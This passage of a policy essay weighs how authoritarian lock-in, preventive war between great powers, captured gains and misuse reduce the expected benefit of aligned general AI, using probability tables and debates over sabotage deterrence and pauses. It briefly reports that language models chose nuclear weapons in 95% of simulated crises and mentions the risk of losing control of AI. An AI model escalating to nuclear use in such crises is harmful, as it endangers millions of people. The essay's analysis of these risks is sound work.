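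The comparison reverses if life under the regime is worse than not living. Longer life then multiplies the harm, and 1,400 years of such a life are 35 times as bad as 40. Caplan wonders whether endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. If each year were ten times as bad as a year of present life is good, a 9% chance of permanent rule would cancel the expected benefit of aligned AI. If people could refuse life extension and die after about 40 years, it would take a 76% chance to cancel the benefit. The freedom to refuse would therefore be one of the most valuable protections to keep, and a ruler intent on cruelty would have a strong reason to remove it.

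### How likely is it?

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least 1,000 more. He raises this to 25% if the number of countries falls to one, and lowers it to 0.1% if the number does not fall. He made these estimates in 2008, presents them as personal judgments that involve guesswork, and was thinking mainly of countries merging gradually, not of a group seizing power with AI. His 5% also includes part of the baseline risk. If aligned AI brings only 120 more years of life and the regime takes centuries to emerge, most people now alive would die before it did.

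80,000 Hours estimates a 0.3% chance of permanent authoritarian rule over roughly the next century. It multiplies a 25% chance that technology, particularly AI, makes such rule possible by a 25% chance that somebody attempts it and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. It is unsure of all three numbers and gives no data for them. The discount to general AI's benefits applies only if general AI arrives, so the first number may be too low for this purpose. If general AI were certain to make permanent rule possible, the estimate would be 1.25%.

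At that probability, permanent rule that supplied the treatment but made life worth nothing would lower the expected benefit by about 1.3%. If it left life half as good as now, it would lower the benefit by about 0.6%. A regime confined to one country would do less damage averaged over the world's population, of which the United States, for example, has about 4%. But Forethought warns that whoever seized power in the leading AI country might then control the rest.

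Neither estimate is well founded, and neither covers the milder rule by oligarchs that Hadshar describes, which seems considerably more likely. If permanent authoritarian rule made life worthless, its probability would have to be about 19% to take away a fifth of the benefit, some fifteen times the adjusted figure from 80,000 Hours. But if the rule were so cruel that each year was ten times as bad as present life is good, and people could not refuse the treatment, a 1.25% chance would be enough to take away 14% of the benefit.

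## How much could a war between great powers take away?

A government that expected a rival to gain lasting control of the world through AI might start a war before the rival's system was ready. If both countries had nuclear weapons, the war could kill billions of people, many of them in countries that had taken no part in the AI race.

### How the approach of general AI could start a war

In a preventive war, a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, considers how AI might lead to such a war. The attacker could strike data centres, chip factories, power stations or researchers, using anything from missiles to hackers and assassins. States have used or considered nearly all of these methods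 against nuclear programmes.

Falling behind in an arms race has not always driven states to attack. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that China deters the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads, even though the United States has 3,700. But leaders seem to think of AI as a contest in which second place means total and perhaps permanent defeat. A leader who believes that has much more reason to gamble on a war.

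Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three ways this pressure could lead to war and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They think a state is more likely to start a war to keep a monopoly on general AI than to stop a rival from gaining one. If so, the danger would continue after the first state gained general AI, because it might attack a rival that was about to catch up.

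A state could also attack because it had misjudged its rival. Spies can't easily tell how capable an AI system is or what it would do in battle. Americans misjudged even weapons that could be counted, wrongly believing in the 1950s that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in bombers and then in missiles. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that this uncertainty makes the years before general AI more dangerous than its arrival. But RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that leaders may avoid great risks when they can't tell how large or how close the threat is.

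The most dangerous misjudgment would concern nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts convened by RAND warned that AI could lead states to believe their nuclear forces were becoming vulnerable. A state that expected to lose its weapons to an enemy's first strike would be tempted to launch them early in a crisis.

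James Fearon, another contributor to the 2025 collection, doubts that AI could enable a state to disarm a nuclear power. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at almost the same moment, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. The defender could make this harder with decoys. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't fully protect the attacker, since the defender could smuggle bombs into its cities.

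Fearon's argument about what AI could do is convincing, but Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe. Their precautions can be dangerous too. Fearon suggests that a state worried about hackers could program its missiles in advance so they need no contact after launch, which would presumably leave no way to call them back. According to AI Frontiers, new missiles that manoeuvre in flight could also cut the time to decide whether an attack is real from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

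Giving AI control of nuclear weapons seems a less likely cause of war. Language models resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time in crises simulated by King's College London. But political leaders are reluctant to hand over such an important decision, and in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch them.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose turning the temptation to attack into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. Every state would expect this, so none would have much reason to try.

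The sabotage would escalate in steps, from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. States would tell one another what would provoke sabotage. The clearest trigger would be a large number of AI systems designing their successors without human help, because that might turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. States would also agree to inspections and avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that rivals could no longer disrupt them.

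Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence stable. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, and the victim usually knows who launched it. AI progress is gradual and partly hidden, so rivals have no obvious point at which to intervene, and a sabotaged project may recover elsewhere. The threat of sabotage may also be unconvincing. In 2018 the United States declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

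Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that sabotage is meant to stop a project, not to punish an attack, so it can work even if nobody knows who did it. They compare such sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They also expect the step from automated research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to act. They argue that most of the danger their critics describe comes from the race and would exist without their proposal.

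This answers the comparison with nuclear retaliation well, but it answers the fear of escalation less well, because a state whose data centres are under attack may hit back whatever the attacker's purpose. The Iranian example is not very reassuring either, because the United States and Iran were at war in 2026 and, according to AI Frontiers, nuclear weapons may have been part of the reason.

A group at RAND led by Iskander Rehman also objected that a state that gives in to the threat loses its AI project, which is roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would warn everyone else. If that is all the threat achieves, it delays the confrontation but doesn't prevent it. Protection could also make the confrontation worse.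 *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile attack would remain.

Other proposals are meant to make an attack less attractive. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and prepare defences against whatever weapons a rival's AI produces. A country that could withstand a rival reaching AGI first would have less reason to start a war to prevent it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise recommends restraint and mutual assurances in place of threats.

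### Why general AI might not lead to war

Leaders may never be sure enough that a rival is gaining a decisive lead to risk a war over it. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States and thought it could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to. An article in Lawfare argues that new weapons have always spread quickly to other countries able to build them, and that AI will spread faster still. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Leaders who share that doubt would have little reason to bomb a data centre to prevent it.

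A short lead is less reassuring if AI starts to improve itself, because six months might then be worth decades of ordinary research. Even so, Fearon argues that great wealth and better conventional weapons would not let a state conquer a nuclear rival. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. If leaders accepted this argument, losing the race would frighten them less. A smaller advantage for the winner also makes a joint pause easier to sustain in the game theory of Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

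AI might also help states avoid wars. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why states fight when both would be better off agreeing to the likely result without fighting: they hide or misjudge their strength, and they can't trust each other to keep an agreement.

Better forecasts would help with misjudgment. Kreps imagines AI systems that show leaders how the other side would see a blockade or sanctions, and that let rivals compare their expectations. She concludes that fast, fairly open development could be safer than slow, secret development. Her argument assumes that governments can follow one another's progress reasonably well, but secrecy is part of what makes the race dangerous. Fearon also doubts that anyone could tell whether an AI's forecasts of nuclear crises were accurate, since there are almost no past cases to test them on.

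Mistrust is the harder problem. A state that is about to gain an overwhelming lead can promise not to use it, but has no obvious way to hold itself to that promise once it is that strong. Verification could help before then. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that AI is especially good at detection and monitoring, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that could check a data centre and report only whether it was breaking the rules. That would let states prove they were keeping an agreement without revealing their secrets, but they would have to accept the inspections while each still hoped to win the race.

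### How often great powers fight

Great powers fought each other in at least eight wars between 1850 and 1953, from the Crimean War to the Korean War. They have not fought each other in the 73 years since. If something hasn't happened in n years, a simple rule estimates its chance of happening in the next year as 1/(n + 2). That gives about 1.3% a year for a war between great powers, or 12% over a decade. The rule ignores everything except the length of the peace, so it is only a starting point.

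Nuclear weapons probably explain much of that peace, but luck may have helped. Aaron Clauset's *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018) examined all wars between states since 1823. It found that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it clearly differed from the quiet periods that chance produces.

The political scientist Graham Allison gives a much higher base rate in *Destined for War* (2017). He counts 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. But historians dispute his choice of cases, and none of the 12 wars was between nuclear-armed states.

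Recent forecasts also differ widely. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, surveyed 357 strategists and other experts for *Welcome to 2035* (2025), and about 40% expected a world war within ten years. This is a share of respondents, not an estimate of the probability of war. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said about 5% and the median superforecaster about 1%. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median expert gave an 8% chance, and the median superforecaster 4%, that a nuclear catastrophe would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100.

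All these figures are for the total risk of war, including wars over Taiwan, Ukraine or Kashmir that could happen even if nobody were building general AI. Those wars belong to the baseline risk, not the discount. The discount includes any war caused by the race to build general AI, even if it starts before the launch.

### Deaths from blast and famine

The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, which would be some 250 million people today. A nuclear war could kill that many within days, and most of the deaths might come later. Burning cities could send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests around the world.

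In *Global Food Insecurity and Famine from Reduced Crop, Marine Fishery and Livestock Production* (2022), the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated the famine. They simulated how different amounts of soot would affect crops and fisheries, then calculated how many people each country could feed two years after the war. The smaller wars in the table are between India and Pakistan, and the largest is between Russia and the United States with its allies.

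| Weapons used | Soot | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 weapons of 15 kilotons | 16 million tonnes | 52 million | 926 million |
| 250 weapons of 100 kilotons | 37 million tonnes | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

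The famine estimates assume that international trade in food stops, and that each country feeds as many of its people as it can at a survival ration of 1,911 calories a day while everyone else starves. Countries that kept trading, or found food that grows with little sunlight, could save many of those people. But real governments might share the remaining food less efficiently than the calculation assumes.

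The amount of soot is even more uncertain. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war with 100 weapons in *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018) and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cause a nuclear winter. Others, including Alan Robock, who also worked on the famine study, objected that the simulated city contained too little fuel. The amount of soot also depends on the targets, because missile silos in open country burn far less than cities. Without a famine, the largest war in the table would kill 360 million people instead of more than five billion.

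### What the war would cost

If general AI adds a 5% chance of a war that kills two billion people, it adds 100 million expected deaths, about as many as now occur worldwide in 1.6 years.

The loss from these deaths is much smaller as a share of the benefit. Two billion people are about a quarter of humanity, so a 5% chance of losing them lowers the expected benefit by about 1.3% if success brings 1,400 years of life, and by 1.8% if it brings 120 years.

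Those figures hold only if the other 6.2 billion people still receive the benefits on time, which they probably would not after such a war. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and its factories depend on machines and materials from many other countries. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either side might also attack the other's AI industry. Survivors would need to secure food, power and hospitals before rebuilding chip factories.

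If the war delayed the benefits by 20 years, about 880 million of the survivors would die before the benefits arrived, at today's death rate. A 5% chance of war therefore adds 44 million expected deaths to the 100 million, and raises the total from 1.6 to 2.3 years' worth of current deaths. The table counts people who die during the delay as losing the whole benefit.

| When survivors receive the benefits | Discount at a 5% chance of war, if success brings 1,400 years | Discount at a 5% chance, if it brings 120 years |
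|---|---|---|
| On time | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| 20 years late | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| Never | 5.0% | 5.6% |

In the 1,400-year case, a war that ended progress for good would reduce the expected benefit about four times as much as the deaths alone would. The discount would then be nearly the same whether the war killed two billion people or five billion, because the survivors would lose nearly as much as the dead. If hunger and ruined hospitals also shortened each survivor's life by ten years, the bottom row would rise to 6.1% in the 120-year case but would barely change in the 1,400-year case.

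A war with far fewer deaths could still do serious harm by delaying general AI. If fighting over Taiwan destroyed the chip factories and set general AI back five years, about 310 million people worldwide would die of all causes during those years, and some of them would have lived if the AI had arrived on time. A 5% chance of this setback amounts to an expected delay of three months. The delay would do less harm if researchers used the time to make AI safer, though wartime governments might do the opposite.

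A 5% added chance of two billion deaths is a pessimistic assumption, because the median expert puts the total chance that nuclear weapons will kill even 10 million people by 2045 at 5%. Suppose instead that the race raised the chance of a great-power war over ten years from 12% to 17%, and that one such war in five killed two billion people. The added risk of two billion deaths would then be 1%. That is 20 million expected deaths, about as many as now occur worldwide in four months. To add the full 5%, the race would have to raise the chance of war from 12% to 37%.

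The one-in-five figure is invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much the race adds to the risk of war. General AI could also reduce that risk. If better verification and forecasts lowered the ten-year chance of war from 12% to 7%, the same calculation would give 20 million expected lives saved, which would add to the expected benefits of general AI.

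## What do the four dangers take away together, once today's risks are subtracted?

Suppose captured gains and lock-in each had a 60% chance of keeping the benefits of aligned AI from everyone. Adding the two discounts would give 120%, but dangers that only withhold benefits can't take away more than all of them. The sum is too high because it double-counts futures in which both happen. If the two dangers were independent, the chance of at least one happening, and so the correct discount, would be 84%.

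The four dangers are probably related. 80,000 Hours points out that concentrated wealth makes it easier to gain political influence and prepare to seize power, and that whoever seizes power can then amass more wealth. Conflict between great powers might also push armies to deploy AI before anyone has tested it properly, which would help people plotting a coup.

80,000 Hours illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, which automates AI research in 2029. Fearing China, the American government puts all the country's AI development under one council. Apex secures three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2035 the American economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated, and the advisers are steering the council towards whatever suits Apex. The story combines an international race, captured gains and the loss of democratic control, but their harms can't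 simply be added together, because each person can lose the long life only once.

Adding the discounts can also give too low a total. If half the world waits ten years for the new medicine, the discount is about 4%. If a regime supplies the medicine to everyone but makes life a tenth worse, the discount is about 10%. But if that regime takes power during the ten years and permanently denies the other half the medicine, the discount is about 55%, rather than the 14% that adding gives.

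### Five cases that don't overlap

Both errors disappear if every aligned outcome goes into exactly one case, and each case has its own probability and average remaining life. This is easier if the cases are sorted by how people end up living rather than by what went wrong first. A war that leads to a dictatorship then counts once, and the average for its case includes the effects of both the deaths and the dictatorship.

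The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration. They are total chances, so they include wars, plagues and tyrannies that would have happened without general AI.

| Case | Chance | Average remaining life, in years of present life | Share of the benefit lost | Share lost at a 3% time discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone benefits | 60% | 1,400 | 0% | 0% |
| Captured gains: 10% of people benefit and the rest live as now | 20% | 176 | 18.0% | 18.0% |
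| Lock-in: everyone gets the treatment, but life is 30% as good as now | 10% | 420 | 7.2% | 15.9% |
| Misuse: a quarter of people die and the rest benefit | 5% | 1,050 | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| War: half of people die and the rest live as now | 5% | 20 | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| All cases | 100% | 971 | 32% | 45% |

The cases don't overlap, so their losses add up. With these losses included, if the AI is certain to be aligned, a year's delay takes about 23 years of life from each person in the model instead of 34, a fall of 32%. The best wait hardly changes. It grows from 8.8 years to 9.1 if the misalignment risk starts at 50% and falls 5% a year.

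With a 3% time discount rate, the loss from a year's delay falls by 45%, and the best wait grows from 15.3 years to 22.6. The lock-in case accounts for much of the difference. Without time discounting, 1,400 years at 30% of present quality are worth 420 ordinary years, more than ten times what people have now. At 3% they are worth about 10 years, while an ordinary life without general AI is worth about 18, so people in that case would be better off if nobody had built it.

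The dangers also affect the best date more if success brings only 120 years of life. The discount is then 37% without time discounting, and the best wait grows from 16.1 to 19.6 years.

Some futures could fit two cases. If half the wars ended with a dictator who gave the survivors the treatment and a life 30% as good as now, average remaining life in those futures would be 210 years instead of 20. Correcting for this overlap would lower the discount by only about a third of a percentage point. With guesses this rough, there is little reason to work out a separate figure for each of the sixteen combinations of the four dangers.

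The losses in the table don't show how much people would gain by preventing each danger. If captured gains financed half of the coups that led to lock-in, sharing the gains would also prevent those coups. It would then recover almost 22% of the benefit, more than the 18% the table lists under captured gains.

### Which guesses matter most

The next table doubles the probability of each danger in turn and takes the difference from the case in which everyone benefits.

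| Probability doubled | Discount | Best wait | Discount at a 3% time discount rate | Best wait at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 9.1 years | 45% | 22.6 years |
| Captured gains (to 40%) | 50% | 9.3 years | 63% | 28.2 years |
| Lock-in (to 20%) | 39% | 9.2 years | 61% | 27.4 years |
| Misuse (to 10%) | 33% | 9.1 years | 48% | 23.3 years |
| War (to 10%) | 37% | 9.1 years | 53% | 24.8 years |

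Misuse reduces the expected benefits least because the survivors still benefit. Even if it killed everyone in the 5% of cases where it occurs, the combined reduction without time discounting would rise only from 32% to 35%.

Captured gains have the most effect, partly because they are likely in the example but mostly because they are permanent. If half the world instead waited ten years for the gains in those cases, the discount for all the dangers together would be about 14%. HIV drugs did eventually reach poor countries, so the guess that the capture is permanent, which affects the result most, is also one of the more pessimistic guesses in the example.

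The example is pessimistic about lock-in and war too. If lock-in had a 1.25% chance, the adjusted figure from 80,000 Hours, and war and misuse had a 1% chance each, those three dangers together would take away only about 2% of the benefit. With the estimate for captured gains unchanged, all four dangers would take away 20%.

A cruel enough regime could eliminate the whole expected benefit. With a 10% chance of lock-in and the other cases unchanged, this happens if people can't refuse the treatment and a year under the regime is more than about six times as bad as a year of present life is good. How bad life could become under permanent rule is harder to estimate than any of the probabilities, and the model includes no limit on it.

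### Risks that would exist anyway

Some of the risk of war, plague and tyranny in the example would exist without general AI. If that share is half for each, the discount caused by general AI falls from 32% to 25%. Captured gains account for 18 of those 25 percentage points, and this part is not reduced because without general AI there would be no gains to capture.

Subtracting the baseline measures the harm from general AI more fairly, but it doesn't restore the lost benefits. If a war over Kashmir would have happened anyway and it destroys the chip factories, the survivors still go without the medicine. Average remaining life after an aligned launch is still 971 years, whatever caused the war. Without general AI, the baseline dangers shorten average remaining life only from 40 years to about 38, so the expected benefit of an aligned launch stays at a little over 930 years.

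The 25% is the right figure for judging whether general AI makes the world more dangerous, but choosing a launch date requires the 971 years and a realistic estimate of how many people will die before the launch.

A war that breaks out before the launch is easy to count twice. If the race to build general AI causes the war, its deaths can count toward the discount or the death rate during the wait, but not both.

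### Carlsmith's figures

In an essay on restraining AI development, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, uses simple figures for today's risks. He puts the average person's chance of dying in a given year at 0.75%, based on about 60 million deaths among 8 billion people. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, at 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. Such a catastrophe would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

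Carlsmith's 0.1% a year is a rough guess, rounded up from another philosopher's estimate of about 6% over a century. Even if every such catastrophe killed everyone, that rate would mean about 8 million expected deaths a year, compared with 62 million from ordinary causes. For people now alive, disease and old age therefore make up much more of the baseline than catastrophes do, although discussions of it focus mostly on catastrophes.

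Carlsmith uses the figures to ask how fast safety research must progress to justify waiting. Someone who waits a year has a 0.75% chance of dying before the launch, so the wait is roughly worthwhile for them if it lowers the misalignment risk by 0.75 percentage points. For the survival of civilisation, the risk needs to fall by only 0.1 points. Allowing for both, he concludes that a fall of somewhere between 0.1 and 1 point a year is enough, even if safe superintelligence would remove all the other risks. He thinks safety research could quite easily achieve this for at least the first few years.

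The exact threshold for people now alive is slightly lower than 0.75 percentage points, because some launches would fail anyway and because people get a year of ordinary life while they wait. In Bostrom's model, with Carlsmith's death rate and a 20% misalignment risk, the first year's wait is worthwhile if the risk falls by more than 0.53 points. Including the four dangers at their illustrative probabilities lowers the threshold to 0.50 points, because people have less to lose by waiting. Adding the 0.1% yearly chance that everyone dies before the launch raises it to 0.58 points.

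These corrections are small and work in opposite directions. They would matter only if safety research were progressing so slowly that a tenth of a point decided the question.

Carlsmith's main doubt about waiting is that the baseline might not stay this low. AI could spread the ability to make biological weapons faster than defences improve. If the yearly chance of everyone dying before the launch rose from 0.1% to 1%, the threshold would rise from 0.58 points to 1.3.

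### General AI as a remedy

Aligned AI might remove many of the dangers that people face now. Bostrom's 1,400-year figure already assumes that it does, because the death rates used to calculate it include no nuclear wars. Adding a further benefit for the wars that AI prevents would count that benefit twice.

This assumption greatly affects the result. If Carlsmith's 0.1% yearly risk continued after the launch and every catastrophe killed everyone, average remaining life would be about 583 years instead of 1,400. That would reduce the benefit by 60%, nearly twice the reduction from the four dangers in the example. The same risk would reduce the benefit by about 16% if success brought 120 years, and by only about 7% if it brought 1,400 years with a 3% time discount rate.

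Forethought gives several reasons to think that AI could lower these risks. People tend to spend a larger share of their income on avoiding disaster as they grow richer, and general AI could make them much richer. It could also help states make promises they can't break. For example, two countries might build a treaty into the AI systems that run their armies, so that neither army could violate it.

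But Forethought expects the yearly risk of a global catastrophe to rise significantly for many years before it falls. Much larger industries could build much larger nuclear arsenals. They could also build swarms of tiny armed drones, and one drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar.

A temporary period of high risk would do existing people less harm than today's risk would if it lasted forever. If the chance of everyone dying were 1% a year (ten times Carlsmith's figure) for the first ten years after the launch and zero after that, average remaining life would be about 1,267 years, a discount of only about 10%. If aligned AI can eventually make the world very safe, its first decade could be much more dangerous than the present and people now alive would still gain enormously on average.

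General AI is a more promising remedy for plagues than for tyranny, because almost any government would want its AI to stop a plague, but a dictator would not ask it to restore democracy. Forethought points out that a group could use AI well short of superintelligence to seize power, and then control the superintelligence when it arrived.

A remedy for one danger can also make another worse. Surveillance that could identify bioterrorists or coup plotters could also identify a government's peaceful opponents. In the illustrative example, surveillance that eliminated catastrophic misuse would recover 1.3% of the benefit. If it also raised the chance of lock-in from 10% to 12%, that would take away 1.4%, and the surveillance would do more harm than good.

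### Dangers that need only weaker AI

Some people argue that giving up superintelligence would not prevent tyranny, because mass surveillance and autonomous weapons don't need it. If they are right, much of the danger is part of today's risks and should be subtracted. A 2026 forum post, *mythos and ai enabled coups*, considers how a coup might happen with existing models, and suggests that the plotters might pressure or infiltrate whichever institution controls the most capable model.

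Suppose weaker AI would produce four-fifths of the lock-in in the example even if nobody built anything more capable. General AI would then account for 1.4 of the 7.2 percentage points in the discount from lock-in. Giving up general AI would also leave the victims of the regimes that weaker AI locked in without the treatment. In the model, they would have 40 years at 30% of present quality, worth 12 ordinary years, instead of 1,400 years at that quality, worth 420.

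The argument is convincing about seizing power but weaker about keeping it forever. Without general AI, a ruler would still grow old and depend on human officials. The regime would be much more likely to fall within decades, so subtracting the whole chance of such an AI-assisted dictatorship from the chance of a permanent one is a mistake.

The argument applies more fully to misuse, since the language models in the epidemic forecasts were far less capable than general AI. It applies less to preventive war, because leaders who expected AI to stay at its present level would have less reason to fear a rival.

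If development stopped just short of general AI, the baseline would be higher than it is today. Bostrom thinks any dramatic change in death rates around that time would more likely be a rise than a fall, partly because new medicines need long trials. If the death rate doubled, as it does in one version of his model, about 62 million more people would die each year. Over four years, those extra deaths would equal the share of humanity killed in the Second World War. That is far above Carlsmith's 0.1%, so the doubling is better treated as a test of the model than as a forecast.

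Weaker AI could also lower the baseline by finding treatments for ageing. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, without general AI. They could then wait 50 years for a safer launch with no greater risk of dying first than they now face in less than ten years. General AI would also bring a smaller medical benefit, because people would already have much of the longer life it could bring.

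## Does delay make these dangers smaller or larger?

A two-year delay gives vaccine makers more time to prepare, but it also gives attackers more time to use existing AI. Dangers that shrink during the delay are a reason to launch later, while those that grow are a reason to launch sooner. Carlsmith guesses that, in general, the risks of AI other than misalignment strengthen the case for slowing down. He is much less sure about concentrated power, which some kinds of slowdown could make worse.

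### Carlsmith's case for brakes

Safety research takes time, and if companies keep building stronger AI before they know how to make it safe, they may eventually build a system that kills everyone. Carlsmith thinks that people who accept this possibility but reject any serious slowdown are in effect saying "our plan is to die".

He wants companies and governments to be able to slow down when the evidence calls for it, which he calls "building the brakes". They would set safety standards for each new level of capability, and development would continue once a company met them. He thinks giving up superintelligence permanently would be a serious mistake, but he expects that a wiser and better coordinated world would spend several years making it safe first.

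How long a slowdown could last depends heavily on computer chips. The strongest AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, so inspectors can check for violations by counting chips. But better algorithms steadily reduce the number of chips a project needs. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half.

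Progress might be slower during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, or it might be faster if AI did more of the research. Carlsmith's best guess is that chip controls could hold for at least a few years but perhaps not for decades. He thinks the first few years would be the most valuable for safety research anyway.

He worries mainly that enforcing a slowdown might concentrate power dangerously and that democracies might lose ground to authoritarian states. He accepts that these dangers could become a reason not to slow down even while a significant risk of misalignment remained.

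### Who slows down

A leading company can slow down on its own until its rivals catch up, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". It needs nobody's permission and gains no power over anyone else, but it doesn't get much time, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei's remarks in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company can also drop out of the race and keep publishing safety research, but the companies that stay in still pose the risk.

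One country can make all its companies slow down together. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the group thinks the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

Nobody knows how much a year's delay would reduce the danger. If misalignment risk starts at 50% and falls each year by 5% of its current level, one year lowers it to 47.5%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a more hopeful scenario, in which a company puts as much computing power as it can into safety research and delays each level of capability by up to a year. The risk of losing control of AI then falls from 75% to 8%. But it falls that far only if safety research can halve the danger every few months. Nobody has measured how productive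 the research is, so the scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgments.

| Who slows down | How long it could last | Main new danger |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company | Weeks or months | A less careful company takes the lead |
| One country | Up to about a year before a rival catches up | An authoritarian state takes the lead |
| All the major powers | A few years, perhaps longer | Secret projects, and an enforcement body with too much power |

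A single company or country that wants to stay ahead therefore cannot wait the nine years or so that worked out best in the earlier examples. A delay that long would need an agreement among the major powers, and even that might not last long enough.

### When each side would rather wait

A country may not always gain by cheating on such an agreement, though many people think it would and so consider the agreement hopeless. In an example from Carlsmith, a country believes the chance of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and only 10% if both go slower.

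If the rival is rushing, the country has good reason to rush too, because winning would be safer than losing and would put it in charge afterwards. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, so the country may prefer to hold back as well, even without a treaty. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a situation in which both sides do best by cooperating, but each will cooperate only if it expects the other to.

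Carlsmith doesn't specify how much the country would dislike a world led by its rival, but the result depends on it. Count extinction as 0, a world the country leads as 1, and a world its rival leads as w. If both go slower, suppose the result is halfway between the two. When the rival holds back, the country should do the same if

0.9 × (1 + w)/2 > 0.5

which means that w must be above about 0.11. A government that thinks the rival's world would be even a fifth as good as its own should wait. One that expects permanent tyranny, with lives worth nothing, should rush even though its rival is waiting.

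The country's estimate of the risk matters just as much. If it thought that rushing carried a 15% chance of extinction instead of 50%, while the risk from going slower was still 10%, w would have to be above 0.89. Carlsmith also warns that some leaders may not believe in the risk at all. They would rush whatever others did and have no interest in an agreement.

Roussel and colleagues study the same choice with a leading state and a state that is behind. Each can pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Depending on how bad the states think a catastrophe would be, how large the lead is and how much the winner gains, there are four possible results:

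- Both pause without needing to trust each other, because they fear a catastrophe more than they fear losing.
- Both race, because they fear losing more. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Each is willing to pause if it trusts the other to pause, as in Carlsmith's example.
- The leader pauses, but the other state races because it sees a chance to overtake.

The last case is the standard objection to slowing down alone. A pause that let the other state catch up could also bring about the second case and end in a sprint. Roussel and colleagues find that the conditions for a joint pause look limited, but they think these are becoming more favourable as more people worry about losing control of AI. They also find that states are more willing to pause when they are unsure whether superintelligence is possible. That doubt will presumably fade as AI improves, which could make states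 less willing to pause.

### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm, several of them political. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to accept a later one. If people warn of disaster and none happens, others may ignore their next warning. A badly designed law could burden researchers with paperwork without reducing the danger. A bitter campaign could radicalise some supporters and drive AI companies to play down the risks.

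He also warns that if chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause in training stronger models, AI could leap ahead once training resumed, and people would have had no practice with the stages in between. Officials might also keep extending the pause until it became a permanent ban.

A reader of Bostrom's paper replied that many of these are ways for a pause to fail, and that a failed pause may be no worse than no pause. That is a fair answer to the worry about paperwork, but not to the worries about a permanent ban or a sudden leap, which could leave people in more danger than steady progress would have.

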